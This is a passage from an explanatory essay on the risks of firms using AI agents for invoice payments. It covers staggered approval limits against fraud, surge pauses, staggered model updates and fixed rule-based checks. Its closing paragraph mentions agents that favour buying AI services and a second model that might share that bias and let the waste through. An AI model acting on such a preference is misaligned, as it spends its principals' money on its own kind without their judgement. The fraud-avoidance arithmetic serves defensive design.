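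Using more model providers didn't help because the agents' opinions mostly led them to move money between shares. The whole market fell when automatic rules required many agents to reduce risk at the same moment, and agents followed those rules whichever model they used.

Payments work differently because a model that misreads a credit note loses the firm money directly, so the single-provider experiment is a closer comparison than the sell-off. Kohli's agents also followed programmed rules and weren't language models. His main figure for how alike different models are comes from Ross and colleagues, so his results aren't independent evidence of that similarity.

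His more successful measures have rough equivalents in payments. One is for firms to set different limits. If every firm lets its agent pay invoices up to $5,000 without review, a bogus invoice for $4,800 passes at every firm. Suppose instead that the limits were spread evenly from $2,000 to $8,000, and that people caught every bogus invoice above them. The same invoice would pass at 53% of firms. The best option for a thief who knew the spread would be an invoice for $4,000, which would pass at two-thirds of firms and bring in an average of about $2,670 per firm, 44% less than the $4,800 per firm under the shared limit. Firms with low limits would have more invoices to review, and firms with high ones could lose more on a single payment, so neither group would have much reason to adopt its limit voluntarily.

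A payables platform could also copy the limit on surges by pausing payments to any new recipient once 50 clients had started paying it in the same week. This would catch a diversion into one new account early. But it would also delay payment to an honest supplier that had just gained many clients, and a thief with enough accounts could stay below the threshold.

A thief could also spread the victims across several platforms, which would then have to combine their counts. Kohli suggests that platforms pool only totals, with random noise added to hide each client's activity. In his simulation, this worked almost perfectly with a million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the trading limit on another 23% of days. A scheme with only 10,000 firms would probably need to accept less privacy or collect totals over longer periods.

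### Staggered updates

Kohli's agents staggered their trades, which is different from firms staggering their software updates. Nobody seems to have tested staggered updates for payment agents, but the trade-off is easy to calculate.

Suppose a new version of a model has a serious fault that someone discovers 14 days after the first firms install it. If all 10,000 firms install it on the same day, they use the faulty version for a total of 140,000 firm-days. If 1,000 firms install it each week, only two groups have it when the fault is discovered, and the total is 21,000 firm-days.

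If discovery takes longer because fewer firms have the fault, the benefit shrinks. If it takes 35 days, five groups have installed the new version by then, and total exposure to the fault is 105,000 firm-days. Staggering also delays improvements. If the new version repairs a fault, the later groups keep the old version for a combined 315,000 firm-days while they wait.

Firms could install urgent repairs without waiting their turn, but the riskiest updates might then reach everyone at once. Teleborsa reports that AI is speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which pushes organizations to update the same systems at the same time. A purchasing firm can reasonably wait a few weeks before installing a routine update, provided it doesn't also postpone security fixes. Waiting won't protect it from a fault present in every version.

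### Checks that use no model

A fixed rule in ordinary software doesn't interpret invoices, so it doesn't share a model's tendency to misread certain ones. It can compare the amount on an invoice with the amount on the order, refuse a second payment with the same invoice number, or block a bank account less than five days old. The rule works the same way whichever model the firm uses, and an auditor can read it and verify that it hasn't changed.

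A match with the order proves little if an agent wrote the wrong price in it. For the rule to be an independent check, at least one of the figures has to come from a source that no agent has interpreted, such as a barcode scan in the warehouse or a price list that a person entered.

Rules also stop payments that are fine. If a rule holds 2% of the furniture maker's 10,000 annual invoices and each takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 33 hours a year checking, which costs roughly $1,700 at $50 an hour. That is cheap, but a stricter rule that held 20% would cost ten times as much and might cancel out most of what the agent saves. Someone also has to update the rules when suppliers change their prices or how they bill.

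A rule can also be a shared cause of failure if one software company supplies it to all its customers. The standard match with a purchase order let through most of the probable duplicates that Trustmi found, and every firm that relies on that match could have a similar gap. Such a gap is easier to repair than a fault in a model, because someone who finds it can see exactly which payments it lets through.

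More importantly, a simple rule can't judge whether a firm needed what it bought. The extra $60 a month in AI services would pass because it would have a valid order, a matching invoice and an approved supplier. A second model might question the purchase, unless it shared the preference for buying AI services. A fixed budget for those services would cap the waste even if no model recognized it, but a person would have to decide how much the firm needs.
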